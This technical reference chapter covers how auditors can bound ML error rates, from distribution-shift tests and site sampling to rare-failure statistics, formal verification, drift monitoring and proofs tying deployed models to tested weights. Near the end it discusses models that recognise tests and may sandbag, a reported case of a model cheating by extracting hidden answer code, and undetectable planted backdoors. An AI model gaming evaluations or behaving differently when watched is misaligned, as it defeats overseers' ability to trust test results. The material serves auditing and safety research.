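Another approach is to check the new inputs before relying on a guarantee. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) formalises this check. A program receives labelled cases from the old population and unlabelled cases from the new one, then accepts or rejects the new population. If it accepts, the classifier has a low error on the new population, with high probability. The definition also requires the program to accept whenever the inputs have not changed, which rules out a program that rejects everything.

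This avoids having to assume in advance that the shift is small. But the proofs cover only simple classifiers, such as those that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, and old inputs that follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve. They also require that one such classifier fit both populations. Deep networks applied to photographs do not meet these conditions.

Developers often use an ordinary statistical test for differences between old and new inputs. If it finds a difference, they have good reason to collect labels. If it finds none, the sample may have been too small or the test may have compared the wrong features. Neither kind of test can detect that a customer has adopted a stricter definition of a scratch, because the photographs stay the same.

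| Method | What it needs from the new population | What the auditor has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by input | The shares of the groups, or unlabelled cases | Unchanged answers for the same inputs, no new kinds of input, correct weights |
| Reweighting by class | The class frequencies | Unchanged appearance of each class |
| Worst-group limit | Nothing | No new groups, unchanged error within each group |
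| Accept-or-reject test with a proof | Unlabelled cases | A known distribution of old inputs, and a simple rule that fits both populations |
| Fresh labelled test | Labelled cases | That later cases at the site will resemble the sample |

A fresh labelled test has the weakest assumption, and for the Spanish factory it may need only a few hundred parts.

### Choosing sites and conditions

If the developer's claim names specific sites, the auditor can test a separate sample from each one. A claim about "new sites" in general covers a population of sites, so the auditor needs a list of eligible sites, a random draw from that list, and a random sample of cases at each chosen site.

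The number of sites can matter more than the number of cases, because cases from one site share its cameras, staff and habits. Suppose the error rate averages 5% across sites and varies between them with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The formula for repeated answers to the same question applies here, with sites in place of questions and cases in place of answers. Testing more cases per site therefore reduces the uncertainty from variation within sites, but not the uncertainty from variation between them.

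| Sites | Cases per site | Total cases | Standard error of the average | Equivalent number of independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.3 points | 89 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.8 points | about 690 |

The test at thirty sites uses a tenth of the cases and is almost three times as precise.

An average over sites can still hide some where the network fails. To limit the share of such sites, the auditor can treat each site as one case that passes or fails and use the exact binomial limit. If every site in a random draw passes, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at least the following share of all eligible sites would pass:

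| Sites tested, all passing | Guaranteed share of sites that would pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A network may pass by luck at some sites where its performance is inadequate, but if the chance of this is at most 5% at each such site, the figure for 30 sites hardly changes. The sample at each site also has to be large enough for a good network to pass reliably, or it will probably fail at at least one of the 30 by chance.

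By this standard, even large validation studies cover few sites. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used its second sepsis model in August 2025, but the 2026 study covered only four health systems. Even if those four had been chosen at random and the model had met a fixed requirement at all of them, up to about half of the organisations could still fall short. The four were instead systems whose researchers took part in the study. The researchers advised each hospital to validate the model locally, which follows from both the small number of systems and the differences between them.

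If an auditor can test only a few sites, it is better to choose ones that differ from each other than ones that are convenient. For the scratch detector, these might include the factories with the oldest camera, the brightest lamps and the most green parts. If the network fails at any of them, the claim that it works at every site is false. Passing at all of them is encouraging, but the auditor cannot use the results to put a percentage on how the network will do at other sites, because the auditor did not choose the sites at random. The auditor should finalise the list, like the rest of the test plan, before anyone sees a result, and should report any sites that refused to take part.

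To advertise that the scratch detector meets the 2% limit in at least 90% of European factories, its maker must test it on random samples of parts from about thirty European factories chosen at random. The detector has to pass in all of them.

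## Rare failures and records from operation

A scratch detector can meet its 2% limit at thirty factories and still miss every scratch that goes down to bare steel, because such scratches occur on only one part in 10,000. A buyer worried about rust may want a much stricter claim, such as that at most one part in a million has bare steel showing and still passes. Testers will usually see no failures at such rates, so the auditor has to know how strong the evidence from a clean record is.

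### The rule of three

When a network gets through $n$ independent cases without a failure, the exact binomial limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. For large $n$ this is close to a much simpler figure:

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7.

| Claimed limit | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
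|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 cases | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million cases | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They calculate that even a system at that rate has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

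*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. One copy of the software would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

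They also considered two ways to shorten the test. The first is to run the software faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a month, because testers could finish in 16 days at a tenth of a second per input. But a flight controller already receives ten or more inputs every second. The second is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six fixes. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

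Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The main obstacle is getting 3 million real photographs with correct labels. Computing time is a smaller problem, because a scratch detector can classify stored photographs much faster than the machine makes parts.

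Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

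Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but he accepts that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Disagreement about whether such numbers are attainable is partly about the target, since 30,000 trials are feasible for many systems but 3 billion hours for almost none.

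### Ways to claim more than the trials show

#### Prior confidence

Engineers may have other reasons to trust a system, such as a simple design. Conservative Bayesian inference expresses this trust as a probability and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose that before the test an assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the system never fails in the relevant way. After $n$ trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most $b$ should be at least

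$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The worst case places the remaining belief, $1-\theta$, on failure rates just above $b$, because among the rates that break the limit these are the likeliest to produce a clean record. For a limit of one in 10,000, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after the following number of trials:

| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Failure-free trials needed |
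|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

These percentages are degrees of belief, unlike the confidence levels elsewhere in this reference. The method is useful because it makes assessors state their prior confidence, so others can dispute it, but it does not justify that confidence. To reach 95% confidence in a limit of one failure in a billion hours, an assessor who starts at 90% still needs about 750 million hours of testing, while one who starts at 95% needs none.

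Strigini is sceptical about the grounds for confidence that a system never fails. His talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) starts from the observation that intensive, expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident rates are often wrong. Having 90% confidence that a deep network never fails is especially hard to justify, because nobody can inspect its weights for faults as they would inspect ordinary code.

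#### Stress sampling

An auditor can also test dangerous cases far more often than they occur and then correct for their real frequency. This is the same reweighting that turned Austrian results into a Spanish error rate. Suppose that factory records show bare-steel scratches on at most one part in 10,000. The auditor has 300 such parts made, and the detector finds the scratch on every one. By the rule of three its miss rate on them is at most 1%, so it passes such a part at most once in

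$$10{,}000\times 100=1{,}000{,}000$$

parts. A random sample would have needed 3 million parts to show this.

The saving depends on the auditor's scratches looking like real ones and on the share of one in 10,000 being correct. The result also covers only the failure that the auditor thought of. If the detector passes any part with a drop of oil on it, testing 300 scratched but clean parts will not reveal the problem. Similarly, testing a driverless car on thousands of pedestrians at night does not show how it will respond to an overturned lorry.

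#### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A language model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still comply once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to forecast such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measure the probability of the unwanted response, which they call the elicitation probability. This can be informative even if every sampled answer was a refusal, because the probability may be one in a thousand for one query and one in a billion for another.

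Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions and large enough $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-a}$$

for some constants $c$ and $a$. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extend the curve. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.75, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about 2%.

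They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the measured scores. In the table, an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Extrapolation from the ten highest | Bell curve |
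|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Average error, chance of at least one bad answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

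Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query and checked them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. Their forecasts of when the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

The method is a reasonable way to find out which behaviours need more testing. A high forecast is a good reason to delay a release, but a low one is weak evidence of safety, since a third of the worst-query forecasts were too low and none came with a confidence limit. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The forecasts also depend on users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers, but people trying to get round a refusal change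 their wording until something works.

### Formal verification

All of these methods start from individual cases. A formal verification program instead tries to prove that no input in a region leads to a wrong output. The region is often the set of photographs that differ from a known one by at most a small amount in each pixel.

The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, follows a range of values through the network. Suppose one unit calculates $2x_1-3x_2$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between $0.8-0.9=-0.1$ and $1.2-0.3=0.9$. The program repeats this for every unit. If the lowest possible score for "faulty" is above the highest possible score for "intact", the verdict is "faulty" throughout the region.

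The ranges are safe but often too wide, because the program does not track how values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the program gives $x-x$ a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. The excess grows from layer to layer, so for a deep network the program may fail to prove something true. More exact methods take much more computation.

#### How far proofs reach

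*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified networks with 300 hidden units each for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks have only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so a region of inputs can cover a range of realistic flight situations. Later programs can verify image networks with millions of weights, but usually only for changes of a few brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel, and often only if developers trained the network to be easy to verify.

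A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by at most two levels in either direction, even this small region contains about $10^{2147}$ images. Yet it may contain none of the photographs that the factory's camera will ever take, because a slight movement of the camera changes the pixels at every edge by much more than two levels.

A proof about regions around known cases applies to a new case only if that case falls inside one of the regions. An auditor needs to know how often this happens, and can measure it without labels. If none of 1,000 new photographs falls inside a verified region, the rule of three puts the share that would at no more than about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The proof also shows only that the network's verdict stays constant within each region, so someone still has to establish that the right answer stays constant there too.

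For a language model, the region would have to include every way of asking for, say, a nerve agent, and nobody knows how to write that down as ranges of numbers.

#### Combining proofs with samples

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, propose using verified regions, where the network makes no mistakes, to tighten a statistical limit on the true error. They assume that the auditor knows what share of the population falls in such a region. For a test of 100 cases with a 5% error, they calculate that a region holding 21% of the population would halve the margin. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no verified network.

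The gain is doubtful. The calculation treats the measured error as fixed, although it varies from sample to sample, and a second formula in the same paper reduces the margin by only about 9% for the same region. I would also expect little improvement because, when each verdict is either right or wrong, the number of mistakes in a random sample depends on the true error and not on where the mistakes lie. For five mistakes in 100 cases, the exact binomial limit is about 10% with or without a proof, already lower than the 11% that Walker and Lomuscio's halved margin would give. A verified region can still save inspectors time, because they need not label the cases inside it.

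In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) calculate a range for every weight that contains its final value even if someone replaces up to $k$ training examples. If the network's losses can hardly change under such replacements, the training procedure is stable, and a stable procedure has a small generalisation gap on average. With their default settings and 95% confidence, they multiply the certified stability by about 3.9 to allow for having seen only one training set.

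Their limits are much tighter than earlier limits that use no unproven approximations, and they hold without the usual assumptions about the training method. The experiments used small networks and small classifiers placed on top of frozen language models, with tasks such as recognising hate speech. The limits become looser as networks get deeper.

The main difficulty for an auditor is that the guarantee covers the average gap over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, not the gap of the network the developer is selling. The paper also gives a version for the actual network. With 10,000 training examples, that version takes the largest change in loss that replacing the entire training set could cause and multiplies it by about 246. Certifying a gap of 0.05 would require that change to be below about 0.0002, so the training program would have to ignore its data almost completely.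 The tighter of the paper's practical certificates also needs a fresh labelled sample, which the auditor could use for an ordinary test.

### Records from driverless cars

If no test before release is large enough, the remaining evidence comes from use. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with deaths. That is 154 injury crashes per 100 million miles, but the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 556. Human drivers in the US have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the record could not show whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

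The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash, because a company that records every minor crash will look worse than drivers who do not. Eleven crashes amount to about 850 per 100 million miles, more than four times the 190 that human drivers report. Seven of the 11 were too minor to require a report, and the other four give a rate of about 310, with an interval from 84 to 788. Kalra and Paddock also cite an estimate that the true human rate is about 382, because drivers leave many small crashes unreported.

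Later fleets have driven far enough to support firmer conclusions about injuries. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, the successor to Google's project, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% interval 87% to 99%). This is strong evidence about that kind of crash on those streets, although the company chose where to drive and supplied the mileage.

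A record of 56.7 million miles is too short to reveal much about deaths. Human drivers at the national rate would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would only put an upper bound of 5.3 per 100 million miles on the fleet's death rate, almost five times the human figure. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, and the fleet would still have only about an even chance of passing the test.

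### What operating records leave out

Failures in use enter the record only if someone notices and reports them. If users report one failure in ten, then 30,000 cases without a report put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the rate of reported failures, but only one in 1,000 on the rate of actual failures. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes reports about medical devices but warns that they cannot be used alone to calculate failure rates, because many incidents go unreported and nobody records how often people use each device. A cluster of similar reports can still reveal a fault that nobody tested for.

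Records from operation may also lack the right answer. If inspectors look only at parts the scratch detector flags, they will never see the scratches it misses. The factory can correct this by also having them inspect a random sample of the unflagged parts. The problem is harder to correct in a hospital, because a doctor who responds to a sepsis alert may prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the alert was right.

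#### Software updates

A clean record applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so engineers cannot assume that the repaired program is at least as reliable as the old one. Kaindl and Kramer note that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past use only for exactly the same software, so a retrained network does not qualify.

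If the factory has kept its photographs, the disagreement method can let part of the old version's record count as evidence about the new one. Suppose that version 4.1 made no dangerous mistake on 30,000 parts, and that version 4.2, which was not trained on those photographs, gives the same verdict on every one. At 97.5% confidence, the first result limits version 4.1's rate of dangerous mistakes to about one in 8,000, and the second limits the rate of disagreement between the versions to the same figure. Adding the two limits version 4.2's rate of dangerous mistakes to about one in 4,000 at 95% confidence. Replaying old data is less convincing for a driverless car, because a different decision by the new version would have changed what the sensors recorded next.

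### Drift detection and continuous checking

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a network is in use. The simplest monitors compare recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones, without labels, and can easily miss the changes that matter most. Suppose 1% of parts are scratched, and the detector misses 10% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of intact parts. It flags about 19 of every 1,000 parts. If a failing lamp raises the miss rate to 50%, the detector flags about 15. At 1,000 parts a day, that drop is within ordinary daily variation and would take about two weeks to stand out. A fault that affects only bare-steel scratches would not show up at all.

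A factory that labels a small random sample every day can monitor the error rate directly. But if an engineer calculates a fresh 95% limit each morning and reacts to the first bad one, false alarms will accumulate. Sequential tests avoid this. For the 2% limit, the engineer starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every labelled part:

- If the network was wrong, multiply the score by $0.04/0.02=2$.
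- If it was right, multiply the score by $0.96/0.98\approx0.98$.

While the true error is at most 2%, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the engineer checks it (Ville's inequality). A score of 20 is therefore a sound reason to stop the machine. The score reaches 20 after roughly 400 labelled parts if the error rises to 4%, and after around 4,000 if it rises to 3%. Each day's sample has to be random. A score that fell very low during a long good period will respond slowly, so the engineer should also start new scores at planned times and allow for the extra tests.

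The same method can support a claim that the error is below 2%, instead of raising an alarm. The engineer multiplies the score by $0.995/0.98$ for each right verdict and by $0.005/0.02$ for each wrong one. A perfect record reaches 20 after 198 parts, compared with 149 for a test of fixed size. The extra 49 parts are needed because the engineer can check the score at any time.

### Harm that comes before the evidence

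RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to judge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars are on the road. By then any fault will have harmed people. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, about three people will die over 275 million miles, and measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths.

A developer can reduce customers' exposure to failures by releasing the system in stages and keeping a second safeguard in place at first. The factory could have an inspector recheck every part that the scratch detector passes until it has handled 30,000 without a dangerous miss. That would support a limit of one dangerous miss in 10,000 parts before any customer depended on the detector alone. For a limit of one in a million, the inspector would have to recheck 3 million parts.

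## Whether the tested system is the deployed one, and behaves the same

An inspector who rechecks 30,000 parts learns only about the scratch detector that was running at the time. Every limit on error described so far applies to one fixed rule for turning inputs into answers, and a customer can rely on that limit only if the system in use follows the same rule. The developer may have installed a different system, or the same system may respond differently when someone is testing it.

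### Which changes void a result

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways in which the model behind a paid service can differ from the advertised one without customers noticing. When demand is high, the provider may save money by switching to a smaller model, storing the weights with fewer bits, skipping layers, or reusing an answer to a similar earlier question.

Brundage and colleagues call changes outside the weights "configuration drift". Developers change the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), the filters, the tools, the sources a model can search, and the rules that route requests to different models. An audit can also go wrong at the start if the developer submits a test set-up that no customer uses.

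A change matters if it can alter an answer to a case in the target population.

| Change | What happens to the old result | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different hardware, identical arithmetic | It still holds | Replay a sample of inputs and compare outputs exactly |
| Weights rounded to fewer bits | It covers only the old version | Measure disagreement on unlabelled cases |
| A filter that only withholds answers | The limit on wrong answers given still holds, but refusals may rise | Count how often the filter blocks ordinary requests |
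| New system prompt, tool or search source | It covers only the old set-up | Compare final decisions, or run a new labelled test |
| Retraining | It covers only the old weights | Compare decisions on cases kept out of training, or run a new labelled test |
| Routing some requests to another model | It covers only the mix that the auditor tested | Test each model and weight the results by its share |

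Changes in routing are easy to overlook because each model can stay the same. Suppose the hospital's dosage assistant has an error rate of 1.5%, and the provider starts sending 20% of questions to a cheaper model with an error rate of 6%. The overall error rate rises to 2.4%, so the claim that it is at most 2% becomes false.

### Comparing two versions without labels

The disagreement method is easy to apply to the scratch detector, which gives only two verdicts. Applying it to written answers takes more care, because two versions of a language model rarely produce the same text.

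In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, with two versions that use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The 8-bit versions chose the same next token as the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions in ordinary text. If the differences were independent from one position to the next, even the closer version would exactly reproduce a 200-token answer only about once in 10,000 attempts. Yet accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU hardly changed, at 83.2% for the original and 83.0% and 83.2% for the 8-bit versions.

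The auditor should compare the tested and deployed versions on the decision that the claim is about, such as the recommended dose, and ignore differences in wording. Two versions with equal scores can still behave differently. If each is wrong on 16.8% of questions, they could disagree on up to 33.6% of them, so a group of patients could be worse off with the deployed version even though the average score is the same.

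A system's answers can differ between runs even when its version hasn't changed. Solberg points out that the same weights can give different results depending on the program that runs them, how many requests it processes together and the order in which it adds numbers. One different token can then change the rest of the answer. Before comparing versions, the auditor should run the old one twice on the same questions. If its recommended dose differs between the two runs on 1% of questions, a 1% disagreement with the new version is not evidence that the new version behaves differently.

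A low rate of disagreement is also weak evidence that two versions agree on rare cases. If two versions of the scratch detector agree on 3,000 random parts, they may still disagree on up to one part in 1,000, and those parts could include every one scratched down to bare steel.

### Hashes, commitments and attestation

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash if the hash function is secure. The auditor can print the hash of version 4.1 on the certificate, and a technician can later recompute it from the file installed on machine A. The hash has to cover everything that can affect a verdict, including the program that prepares the photographs and the threshold for calling a part faulty.

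Customers cannot do this check when the model runs on the developer's computers, because they cannot read the file. The developer can sign a statement saying which version produced each answer. The signature proves who made the statement, but Song objects that the statement comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

A commitment is a published value that the developer calculates from the weights and a secret random number. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer cannot later pass it off as a commitment to different ones. Later proofs can therefore refer to it as a fixed value, though on its own it does not show which weights produced an answer.

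Some chips can also sign a record of the software loaded on them. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a way to prove that nobody has tampered with the code. Customers must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and according to Song, the method does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

### Proofs that tie a score to one set of weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, which here are the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to certify a test score:

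1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights.
2. The developer runs the model on every test case and produces a proof that weights with this hash give this output.
3. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the outputs with the right answers and calculate the score.
4. A customer can later challenge an answer received in use, and the developer must prove that weights with the same hash can produce it.

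The fourth step links the test to deployment, and it is useful even if the auditor challenges only a random sample of answers. If a developer passes 59 challenges on answers chosen at random after delivery, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all answers would fail a challenge.

Producing the proofs used to be too slow for any large model. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had 250,000 weights and took 2,781 seconds for each proof. At that rate, a test with 1,000 one-token answers would take 32 days. The table compares this with three later systems, using figures that Solberg reports.

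| System | Weights | Work covered | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, nanoGPT | 250,000 | One output | 2,781 s | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic, 2026 | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens, one output token checked for each | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |

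At Sable's speed, proving the answers to the hospital's 1,000 questions would take about 26 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $64, if each question and answer fits into 4,096 tokens. That is affordable for an audit but still expensive for everyday use, because a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. According to Song, a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial set-up takes to read the prompt.

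zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. Lighter checks are faster but examine only part of the calculation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) records a commitment to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds. The verifier then sees the values along one path through the network, so a single check can miss a change elsewhere.

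#### What the proofs leave open

Large-model proofs such as Sable's and FlashProve's cover a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary computer arithmetic does not give exactly repeatable results. Sable's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions, and its MMLU accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The proven score is for the whole-number version, so the developer has to either deploy that version or measure how often it disagrees with the deployed one.

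Song proposes to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculation the service actually performs, with an allowance for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, measured by computing effort, and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the work. The complete method has so far run mainly on small models, and it took 450 seconds on one with 0.6 billion weights.

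Sable also poses a problem for developers who keep their weights secret, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. An audit needs far fewer, but a service that proved every answer would soon exceed that number.

No proof of this kind shows that the test cases were a random sample, that the expected answers were right, or that the model had never seen the questions. As South and colleagues say, the certificate is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. The proof also doesn't rule out that a model with the same weights behaves differently when it is tested than when customers use it.

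### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 language models with 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use. Each model read the records and answered questions about where they came from. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

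These figures show how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Some of the success may also come from irrelevant clues, since the tests contained many short questions and the real use contained a lot of programming. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies, and they partly corrected for this.

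There is also evidence that models recognise tests without being prompted. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Such figures are only a lower limit on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have altered the internal signals linked to awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence that awareness can affect test results than the model's remarks are.

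#### Why a larger sample does not help

Let $a$ be the share of test cases that a model takes for tests, and $b$ the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Suppose its failure rate is $r_1$ when it takes a case for a test and $r_0$ otherwise. Then

$$\text{failure rate in use}-\text{failure rate in tests}=(a-b)(r_0-r_1)$$

The number of test cases does not appear in this formula. Suppose a model classifies $a=80\%$ of tests and $b=20\%$ of real cases as tests, which is roughly what a model with an AUC of 0.89 could achieve. If it never gives a forbidden answer in cases it classifies as tests, and gives one in 5% of the others, it fails in 1% of tests and 4% of real cases. After 100 failures in 10,000 tests, the exact 95% upper limit on the test failure rate would be about 1.2%. A million tests would bring the limit closer to 1%, but the failure rate for customers would still be 4%.

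Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test than in deployment because it detects that its actions have no real consequences, or may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities.

More realistic tests reduce the difference between $a$ and $b$. One method that Li and colleagues discuss is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Auditors should also use ordinary customer accounts, so that the provider can't give them a better model than customers get. The best sample is a random selection of answers the system has already given to real users, marked afterwards. Auditors can collect it only after release, and they need access to private conversations.

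### When the scoring rule outweighs the sampling error

Models can also exploit a test without changing how they would behave elsewhere. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

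| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

Under the usual scoring rule, sampling error allows for a value up to 3.5 times the estimate. Counting the cheating as success multiplies the estimate by at least 23 for the same model and runs. Testing on more tasks would narrow each interval but wouldn't settle which rule to use.

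The right way to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. A customer who wants tasks done as instructed should count it as failure. For someone who wants an upper limit on what the model could do, 11.3 hours may be too low, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR considered none of the three figures robust and relied partly on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI capabilities. An auditor should choose the scoring rule before the test and also publish the results under the alternatives.

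### Backdoors that queries cannot find

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a network so that only specially altered inputs trigger it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that testing cannot rule this out. Take any classifier $h$. A malicious developer can make a version $\tilde h$ such that every efficient program $A$ that can only submit inputs and read outputs satisfies

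$$P\big(A\text{ finds an input }x\text{ with }h(x)\neq\tilde h(x)\big)\le\operatorname{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the length of a secret key, and $\operatorname{negl}(\lambda)$ is a probability that quickly becomes too small to matter as the key gets longer. "Efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$. Someone with the key, however, can change almost any input slightly and get a different verdict. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

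An ordinary test of average error still works despite the theorem. Drawing random parts and comparing the two networks' outputs is an efficient search. If the outputs differed on a noticeable share of parts, this search would soon find such a part, which would contradict the theorem. The networks' true error rates are therefore practically equal, and a 2% limit from a random sample remains valid for ordinary production.

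No feasible number of queries can support the claim that nobody can make the network give a wrong verdict, even if the auditor chooses the queries cleverly and has a clean copy of the network for comparison. The rule of three doesn't help, because the triggering inputs come from an attacker and practically never occur in a random sample.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for certain methods that learn from randomly generated features, a backdoor can stay undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. A malicious developer can plant the backdoor while following a prescribed training program on prescribed data, by controlling only the random numbers. Training records should therefore show where the random numbers came from, and a concerned auditor could supply them.

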